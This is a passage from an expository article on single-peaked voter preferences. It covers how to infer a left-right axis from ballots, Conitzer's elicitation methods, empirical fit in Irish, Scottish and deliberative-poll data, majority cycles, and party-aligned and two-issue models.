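In the second row, a full ranking helps for a different reason. For each pair of candidates, "x is to the left of y" is either true or false. If a voter ranks y below both x and z, then y can't be between them, which gives conditions that each involve only two of these statements. A computer can quickly choose which statements are true so that all the conditions hold, but the result might be circular, with x left of y, y left of z and z left of x. Each candidate in such a circle is between the other two. A full ranking prevents this because it always puts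 one of the three last, and that candidate can't be between the others.

Fitzsimmons and Lackner also tested a program for rankings with ties on 379 real data sets. It took at most 20 seconds on each, even though some had over 1,000 candidates or over 25,000 different votes.

### Finding the axis from approval ballots

An axis fits a set of approval ballots if each voter's approved candidates are consecutive on it. Testing whether such an axis exists is therefore the consecutive ones problem, with one row per voter. *On the Parallelizability of Approval-Based Committee Rules* (2025) shows that the memory needed for this test grows only with the logarithm of the input size.

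Real ballots usually don't fit any axis perfectly, so the pollster has to choose the axis with the smallest total error. Delemazure, Dong and colleagues (2024) compare five ways to measure this error in *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots*. The last two columns of the table show how much error each measure assigns to two ballots on the axis A, B, C, D, E.

| Rule | What it counts | Approves A, B, D, E | Approves A, E |
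|---|---|---|---|
| Voter deletion | Ballots with a gap | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum flips | Approvals to add or remove to close the gaps | 1 | 1 |
| Ballot completion | Approvals to add to close the gaps | 1 | 3 |
| Minimum swaps | Swaps of neighbours on the axis that would bring the approved candidates together | 2 | 3 |
| Forbidden triples | Ways to pick an unapproved candidate and an approved one on each side | 4 | 3 |

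Ballot completion makes sense if voters leave some candidates off their ballots because they have never heard of them. Voter deletion treats a ballot with one small gap the same as a ballot for only the two candidates at the extremes. But it has an advantage if two candidates are so alike that every voter approves of both or neither. Removing one of them never changes how voter deletion orders the remaining candidates, whereas it can under the other four rules.

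No reasonable rule can always keep the remaining candidates in the same order when one withdraws. Suppose three voters approve of A and B, A and C, and A and D. At least two of B, C and D must be on the same side of A. Say these are B and C. If D withdraws, the only perfect axis puts A between B and C, so the order has to change. A pollster therefore can't always build an axis by adding candidates one at a time to an existing order.

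Delemazure and colleagues tried the rules on an online survey from the 2017 French presidential election, in which 20,076 people gave approval ballots for the 11 candidates. Seven polling institutes had used six left-to-right orders of these candidates. The distance between two orders is the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one into the other, which is at most 27. On average, the forbidden-triples order was 3.7 swaps from the institutes' orders, and the voter-deletion order was 7.7.

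Voter deletion did worse on the 5,796 full rankings in the same survey, producing an order that was 24 swaps from the institutes' orders on average. A full ranking must meet many more conditions than an approval ballot to fit an axis. A voter who puts one minor candidate in an odd place will usually fail to fit the axis, even if she approves of an unbroken run of candidates. The forbidden-triples rule is less affected by such voters, and its order from the rankings was only 5.7 swaps away.

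All five rules tend to put candidates with few approvals near the ends of the axis. If an unpopular candidate is in the centre, many voters will approve of candidates on both sides of her but not of her, and moving her to an end removes all those gaps. The pollster therefore shouldn't conclude from her place near an end that she is an extremist.

Small errors in the order can also change who is in the middle. Delemazure and colleagues ordered the justices of the United States Supreme Court in 65 terms, treating each opinion as a ballot that approves of the justices who joined it. On average, the forbidden-triples order was only 3.4 swaps, out of a possible 18, from the order given by a standard statistical method based on the justices' votes, but the two methods agreed on the median justice in just 66 per cent of terms.

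### Using one voter's ranking in place of the axis

A pollster can also use one voter's ranking to question the next without finding the axis first. He has to learn the first voter's ranking by ordinary sorting. After that, Conitzer's method finds any other voter's full ranking with at most 4m − 6 questions, or about 3m on average in the simulations described earlier. It has three stages:

1. Find the new voter's peak by comparing the candidates one by one and keeping the winner each time. This takes m − 1 questions.
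2. Find the candidates between the two voters' peaks. They are the ones whom the known voter prefers to the new voter's peak and the new voter prefers to the known voter's peak. The two voters must rank these candidates in opposite orders, so the pollster already knows how the new voter ranks them.
3. Add the remaining candidates in the order in which the known voter ranks them. Compare each one with the candidate who is currently last in the new ranking. If the newcomer loses, put her at the bottom. If she wins, compare her with the candidates already in the ranking, from the top down, until she finds her place.

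The pollster can save many questions in the third stage by not starting every search from the top. When a newcomer beats the candidate in last place, the two must be on opposite sides of the new voter's peak. Everyone added later is further out on one side or the other, so they must rank below the newcomer. The pollster can therefore start the next search from the newcomer's place and never has to go back up.

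Conitzer's example has six candidates, here labelled A to F from left to right, though the pollster doesn't know this order. The known ranking is E, F, D, C, B, A. The new voter's ranking is B, A, C, D, E, F.

1. Five questions show that the new voter's peak is B.
2. Besides E, the known voter prefers F, D and C to B. The pollster asks the new voter to compare each of these three with E. She prefers D and C to E, but not F, so C and D are between the peaks. The known voter ranks these four E, D, C, B, so the new voter must rank them B, C, D, E.
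3. F and A remain, and the known voter prefers F. The new voter prefers E to F, so F goes to the bottom.
4. She prefers A to F, so A belongs higher up. She also prefers A to C, so A goes between B and C.

That makes 11 questions, compared with at most five for the bottom-up method on a known axis. The best sorting methods can rank six candidates with ten questions and no other information, so the known ranking saves no questions in this example. Conitzer's worst-case limit is lower than the minimum for sorting only when there are at least 36 candidates.

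### When the voters know the axis but the designer doesn't

Sometimes the person designing the voting rule doesn't know the axis. *Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty* (Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a committee that meets every year to choose a manager. After some discussion, the members agree on what matters most, such as the applicants' ages, and their preferences become single-peaked on that axis. The authority that sets up the committee must choose the voting rule before it knows what the members will agree on.

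A designer who knew the axis could choose from many rules. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 which rules treat voters equally, elect any candidate who is everybody's first choice, and never reward a voter for lying about her preferences. Each such rule adds n − 1 fixed ballots to the n voters' peaks and takes the median of the whole list. The designer chooses the fixed ballots' positions on the axis in advance. With five voters and five candidates, there are 70 such rules.

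Under Narayanan's rule, voters report the axis as well as their preferences, and each writes down a number. If all of them, or all but one, report the same axis, the rule uses it, so nobody can change the axis alone. Otherwise, whoever wrote the highest number gets her favourite candidate. This last step rules out unwanted equilibria in the proof, but few real committees would adopt it.

The main restriction comes from rankings that fit more than one axis. If the voters' rankings fit two possible axes, their incentives are the same on both, so the rule must choose the same winner whichever axis they report. Narayanan shows what this implies if the designer considers every axis possible:

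- With more than three candidates and an odd number of voters, only the median peak qualifies.
- With more than three candidates and an even number of voters, no rule qualifies.
- With three candidates, some other rules also qualify, such as certain rules that take the second peak from one end.

With an odd number of voters, the median passes because it is the Condorcet winner, and majority votes between pairs of candidates depend only on the rankings. Every axis that fits the rankings therefore has the same median peak. With an even number of voters, the number of fixed ballots is odd, so the designer can't divide them equally between the two ends. The rule must then favour one end, and Narayanan proves that with more than three candidates, no way of choosing that end is consistent across all axes.

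The designer has more freedom if she can narrow down the possible axes. If no ranking fits more than one of them, she can choose a different rule for each axis, as long as each rule has at least one fixed ballot at each end of its axis.

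## How often are real preferences single-peaked, and what fails when they are not?

When voters rank many candidates, their rankings seldom fit a common axis. In two Irish constituencies in 2002, the best axis researchers could find fitted fewer than 3 per cent of the complete ballots. Rankings of three or four policy options fit much more often, and on some issues four-fifths of them do. A Condorcet winner usually exists even when many rankings don't fit, because departures from the axis tend to cancel out when the votes are added up, but this doesn't help a pollster infer one voter's first choice.

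### All voters or most voters

Black's theorem assumes that every voter fits the axis. This almost never happens in a large electorate, even if nearly everyone fits. If each of 1,000 voters independently has a 99 per cent chance of fitting, the chance that all of them do is about one in 23,000.

Random rankings are much less likely to fit a single axis. With three candidates, the chance that some axis fits every voter is about 5 per cent for ten random voters and about 0.01 per cent for 25. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) finds that the chance is also very small for random elections in general.

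Real data are only a little more orderly. Boehmer and Schaar drew 6,000 elections, each with 15 candidates and 30 voters, from the collection described earlier. Only 79 (1.3 per cent) were single-peaked, and 77 of those came from weekly rankings of Ultimate Fighting Championship fighters, which change little from one week to the next. In a typical election, making the voters fit one axis would require removing 23 of the 30. Boehmer and Schaar also cite two earlier studies of people's opinions. One found that 0.03 per cent of small elections built from Netflix data were single-peaked, and the other found no sign of single-peakedness in five-candidate elections for president of the American Psychological Association.

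The share of voters whose rankings fit the best left-to-right order of the candidates is a more useful measure than whether every voter fits. Each ranking of m candidates fits 2^(m−1) of the m! possible orders, so the average order fits a fraction 2^(m−1)/m! of the voters, and the best order fits at least that many. This minimum is 67 per cent with three candidates, 33 per cent with four, 13 per cent with five and 0.07 per cent with nine. A share of 70 per cent would therefore be remarkable with nine candidates but not with three.

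### Ballots from Dublin and Glasgow

Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier searched for the best axis in two constituencies from the 2002 Irish general election, using only ballots that ranked every candidate (*Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, 2013).

| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| All ballots | 29,989 | 43,942 |
| Complete ballots | 3,800 | 3,662 |
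| Complete ballots that fit the best axis | 109 (2.9%) | 14 (0.4%) |

The Dublin West figure is about 40 times the minimum, so the rankings aren't random, but an assumption that fails for 97 per cent of voters is no basis for inferring anyone's preferences. Even after Sui and colleagues dropped several candidates who didn't fit from each voter's ranking, choosing them separately for each voter, the best axis fitted only about half the voters in Dublin West and a quarter in Dublin North. Fitting every voter in Dublin West exactly would take at least 35 axes.

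Complete ballots come from a minority of voters, who may not be typical. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) covers nearly 5.5 million ballots from Scottish council elections between 2007 and 2022. Only 13 per cent are complete, and 14 per cent name a single candidate. A voter who has to rank twelve candidates may also give little thought to the lower places, and one careless choice there is enough to stop the ballot from being single-peaked. But when Sui and colleagues included incomplete Irish ballots in a preliminary test, the share that were single-peaked rose only to about 6 per cent in each constituency.

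The left–right order does show up in the vote totals. In *Single-peakedness Based on the Net Preference Matrix*, Spanjaard and Weng test whether the margins in all the two-way votes could have come from some single-peaked electorate. None of the 21 Glasgow wards and three Irish constituencies they tested passed even this weaker test. They then built left–right orders from the parties' positions on Wikipedia and measured how well the margins followed each one. In 20 of the 21 Glasgow wards, at least one of these orders was among the best 0.3 per cent of all possible orders. Some candidates shared a position, so each ward had several Wikipedia orders, but in most wards a random set of the same size would rarely have done as well. The Wikipedia orders did not stand out in Dublin West or Dublin North.

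A pollster may correctly identify an axis that matters in an election and still be wrong to assume that a particular voter's ranking is single-peaked along it.

### Policy options, before and after discussion

Single-peakedness is more plausible for quantities than for candidates. Conitzer argues that the order of possible budgets is beyond dispute, whereas the left–right spectrum only approximates what voters think about politicians, who also differ in charm and in their views on unrelated issues. But even with budgets, some people might want a bridge either fully funded or not built at all, and like half the funding least.

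The best evidence on policy options comes from deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) measured the share of participants whose preferences were single-peaked along the best-fitting axis, on 13 issues in nine such polls.

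| Issue | Options | Participants | Minimum share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue, New Haven | 4 | 132 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| Electricity policies, six Texas polls | 4 | 175–232 | 33% | 37–64% | 50–69% |
| Electricity goals, one Texas poll | 4 | 216 | 33% | 44% | 58% |
| Electricity goals, two Texas polls | 5 | 230 and 232 | 13% | 24% | 33–36% |
| Airport service, New Haven | 3 | 132 | 67% | 77% | 81% |
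| Australia's head of state | 3 | 343 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
| The British monarchy | 3 | 258 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

The minimum assumes that nobody ranks two options equally. Some participants did, which is how the British figure could fall below it.

The two New Haven issues have the highest shares after discussion, and their options differ by degree. The revenue options run from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. The best axis put them in this order before and after the weekend. The Texas goals, such as low cost, a clean environment and new jobs, have no obvious order, and fewer participants fitted any axis.

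On average, the share rose by 10 percentage points, but it didn't rise across the three issues, taken together, that the public had already debated widely. List and colleagues suggest that discussion helps people see a common dimension, for example that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. Two findings support this. On the ten issues with a test of factual knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who scored well at the end and by 5 points among the rest. And when half of the New Haven participants discussed revenue sharing first and the other half discussed it second, each half showed most or all of its increase around the time it discussed the issue. Agreement about first choices fell slightly on average, so people didn't simply converge on the same favourite.

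These figures show the assumption at its best, because the researchers picked the best-fitting axis after seeing the rankings. A pollster who has to choose the axis in advance may get a worse fit. The best-fitting axis also changed during the weekend on eight of the 13 issues. In Australia, the middle option changed from a republic with a directly elected president to a republic with a president appointed by parliament.

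### Why majority cycles are rare anyway

A single voter who doesn't fit can be enough to create a majority cycle. Suppose the axis is A, B, C and there are 101 voters:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 |
| B, C, A | 50 |
| C, A, B | 1 |

If 50 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, another 50 rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50. With B as the middle candidate, only the last voter's preferences are not single-peaked, because that voter ranks B last. The same cycle occurs however large the two equal groups are, so no share of single-peaked voters short of 100 per cent guarantees a Condorcet winner.

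Such cases depend on very close votes, and cycles are rare in practice. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections. Only 74 per cent of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service had one, though a small poll can also lack a winner because of a tie. Given the Dublin results, the American figure can't mean that nearly all voters fit an axis.

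In 1969, the political scientist Richard Niemi simulated groups in which only some voters' preferences were single-peaked on a shared axis. He drew random rankings of three alternatives and found that the majority was more likely to have a consistent ranking when a larger share of voters fitted one axis, and when the group was larger. He didn't explain why. In *Partial Single-Peakedness*, Feld and Grofman (1986) explained the result using what they call net preferences, and extended it to any number of alternatives in large electorates.

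Two voters with opposite rankings cancel out in every two-way vote, so we can remove both without changing any margin. On the axis A, B, C, the only rankings that aren't single-peaked are A, C, B and C, A, B. Their opposites are B, C, A and B, A, C, which are both single-peaked. If each deviating ranking has no more voters than its opposite, we can remove all the deviating voters in this way. Everyone who remains has single-peaked preferences, so there is no majority cycle.

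Suppose a share p of voters fit the axis, divided equally among the four rankings that fit, and the rest are divided equally between the two that don't. Each deviating ranking then has (1 − p)/2 of the voters, and its opposite has p/4. The opposite is more common whenever p is above two-thirds, which is the share that fit when all six rankings are equally likely. Even a slight tendency to fit the axis will therefore prevent cycles if the electorate is large enough.

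Group size matters because random variation can upset this balance in a small group. With three voters drawn at random, the chance of a cycle is 3p²(1 − p)/8, where p is the average share of voters who fit. That is 5.6 per cent if all six rankings are equally likely and 3 per cent if p is nine-tenths. With 1,001 voters and p at four-fifths, the chance is less than one in 100 million. If all six rankings are equally likely, it instead rises to almost 9 per cent as the group grows.

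The explanation depends on enough voters having rankings opposite to those of the deviating voters. In the example with 101 voters, nobody has the ranking B, A, C, so no voter cancels out the one who deviates.

### A left-wing voter with a friend on the right

A pollster who wants to know one voter's first choice can't rely on other voters to cancel his mistake. Conitzer gives an example with eight candidates, here labelled A to H from left to right. The voter is firmly left-wing but friends with E, so she ranks them A, B, C, E, D, F, G, H. Swapping D and E would make her ranking single-peaked.

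The pollster uses the binary search described earlier:

1. He asks about D and E. She prefers E, so he discards A, B, C and D.
2. He asks about F and G. She prefers F.
3. He asks about E and F. She prefers E, so he concludes that E is her first choice.

E is really her fourth choice. Her friendship affected only her answer to the first question, but that answer eliminated her true favourite. If the pollster goes on to build her ranking outward from E, he asks four more questions and gets E, D, C, B, A, F, G, H, which reverses her order of A, B, C and D. All seven answers fit a single-peaked ranking, so he can't tell from them that anything is wrong.

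Conitzer's remedy is for the pollster to check the inferred ranking by asking the voter to compare each candidate with the next one down, which takes m − 1 questions. If all her answers match the ranking, it is correct whether or not other voters fit the axis. In this case the second check fails because she prefers C to D. The pollster then has to sort the candidates without using the axis, though he can reuse the answers he already has.

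The check takes a lot of work. The table shows it combined with the bottom-up method described earlier, on the assumption that the pollster starts again from nothing if a check fails.

| Questions per voter | 8 candidates | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the ranking and check it | 14 | 38 | 198 |
| Sort without the axis, worst case | at least 16 | at least 62 | at least 525 |
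| Share of deviating voters above which the axis saves nothing | about 13% | about 39% | about 62% |

The last row uses the minimum number of questions needed to sort the candidates. With 20 candidates, a pollster who expects 10 per cent of voters to deviate needs 38 + 0.1 × 62, or about 44 questions on average. In an electorate like Dublin West's, where nine candidates stood and 97 per cent of complete ballots didn't fit the axis, the pollster would ask nearly twice as many questions as he would if he ignored the axis.

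Checking also removes most of the advantage of knowing the candidates' numerical positions. A voter who ranks 100 candidates by their distance from her own position can reveal her ranking in 13 answers, but confirming it takes another 99.

If the pollster doesn't know the axis and uses another voter's ranking in its place, both voters' rankings have to be single-peaked on that axis. If a share α of voters deviate, the check can fail for a share 2α − α² of all voters, which is 19 per cent when α is 10 per cent. Conitzer warns against using the same known ranking for everyone, because if that voter deviates, the check will fail for almost everyone. Using the previous voter's ranking each time limits how many checks one deviating voter can affect.

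A pollster who wants only the first choice has a simpler option in the bottom-up method. It finds the voter's true favourite, whatever her preferences are, because every other candidate has lost a comparison by the end. For the left-wing voter, it finds A and gets the whole ranking right except for the order of D and E. It takes seven questions instead of three, as many as a search that doesn't use the axis.

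### Allowing for a known share of deviating voters

A pollster can keep the axis as a rough guide if he knows roughly how many voters deviate from it. In the earlier example, a voter prefers B to D on the axis A, B, C, D, E. Her first choice can't be D, but the pollster can rule out E only if he knows she fits the axis.

To put numbers on this, assume that voters who fit are equally likely to have any of the 16 single-peaked rankings, and that the others are equally likely to have any of the remaining 104. After the voter says that she prefers B to D, the probabilities for her first choice are:

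| Share of voters who deviate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 14.2% | 47.7% | 33.5% | 0% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 16.8% | 44.2% | 27.4% | 0% | 11.5% |

E is still unlikely even if half the voters deviate, so the axis remains useful to the pollster, but he can no longer be certain about E. Real deviating voters may be less random than these. If E is popular for reasons unrelated to the axis, her probability should be higher.

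Part of Black's theorem also holds when a few voters' preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose there are 101 voters, at most ten of them deviate, and the pollster knows everybody's first choice. The median peak, M, is certain to beat every rival to its right if at least 61 voters have their first choice at M or to its left. Even if ten of those voters deviate, the other 51 are a majority who prefer M to any of those rivals. If at least 61 voters also have their first choice at M or to its right, M is certain to be the Condorcet winner. Both conditions can hold only if at least 21 voters have M as their first choice.

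### When voters agree on the parties but not on the candidates

Voters may agree that one party is to the left of another but disagree about where each politician stands within a party. In *Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections*, Faliszewski, Kaźmierowski and colleagues (2025) call preferences party-aligned single-peaked if each voter's ranking is single-peaked on her own left-right axis, where all voters put the parties in the same order but each can order the candidates within a party differently.

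Suppose three parties have two candidates each: A1 and A2 on the left, B1 and B2 in the centre, and C1 and C2 on the right. A voter prefers A1 to B1.

- If everyone shares the axis A1, A2, B1, B2, C1, C2, her first choice must be A1 or A2.
- If voters agree only on the parties, it could also be B2. She may see B2 as close to the left and B1 as close to the right, and have the ranking B2, A1, B1, C1, C2, A2.

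The pollster can still exclude B1, C1 and C2. In general, if a voter prefers x to y, and x and y belong to different parties, her first choice can't be y or anyone in a party on the far side of y's party from x. If x and y belong to the same party, the comparison excludes only y.

The model also restricts how she ranks whole parties. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that, on each side of her favourite candidate's party, she must prefer every member of a nearer party to every member of a further one. The constraint on her favourite's own party is weaker, but if it has a neighbour on each side, she must prefer all its members to everyone in at least one of those neighbours. So the voter above must prefer both B1 and B2 to both C1 and C2, whichever of the three possible candidates is her favourite.

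With only two parties, the model allows every ranking, including the three that form a majority cycle. With more parties, a cycle among members of the same party is still possible. But if each party nominates one candidate, all voters place the nominees in the same order, so their preferences among the nominees are single-peaked and Black's theorem applies again. The choice of nominee still matters, because a party that replaces its nominee may gain some voters and lose others who see the new one differently.

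### Two issues

Some electorates care about two issues that don't fit on a single left-right scale, such as taxes and immigration. A candidate who is in the middle on one may be at an extreme on the other, so voters may be free to rank any candidate last.

Suppose three candidates and three voters have positions on two scales, and each voter ranks the candidates by straight-line distance.

| | First issue | Second issue | Ranking |
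|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0 | 1 | |
| Candidate B | 6 | 0 | |
| Candidate C | 3 | 5 | |
| Voter 1 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Voter 2 | 5 | 2 | B, C, A |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 3 | C, A, B |

C is in the middle on the first issue and A is in the middle on the second. The rankings form the same majority cycle that Condorcet described.

Adding a compromise candidate doesn't solve the problem. A candidate D at (2, 2) would hold the median voter position on each issue, but voters 1 and 2 would both prefer a candidate at (2.5, 1.5), who is closer to each of them.

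The same is true of any other position. If a point isn't on the straight line between two voters, some point on that line is closer to both of them, and with three voters those two are a majority. To avoid losing to any rival, a point would have to be on all three sides of the triangle the voters form, and no point is. With one issue, the voters are on a single line, and the middle voter's position can't lose because it is between the other two.

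Two issues describe the Irish ballots much better than one. Sui and colleagues use a two-dimensional version of single-peakedness that doesn't need distances: a voter must prefer x to y if x lies between her first choice and y on both axes. Their best pair of axes fitted 66 per cent of the complete ballots in Dublin West and 47 per cent in Dublin North. When they dropped up to two candidates from each ranking in Dublin West and up to three in Dublin North, more than 99 per cent fitted.

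Much of this improvement arises because the two-dimensional model allows far more rankings than a single axis does. With four candidates or fewer, two axes can allow every possible ranking. With nine candidates ordered A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I on one issue and F, G, H, I, A, B, C, D, E on the other, 22 per cent of all possible rankings fit, compared with 0.07 per cent for a single axis. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the two-dimensional model has less predictive power.

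A pollster who knows both orders therefore learns less from each answer. On a single axis from A to I, a voter who prefers A to F can't have F, G, H or I as her first choice. With the two orders above, the same answer excludes only F.
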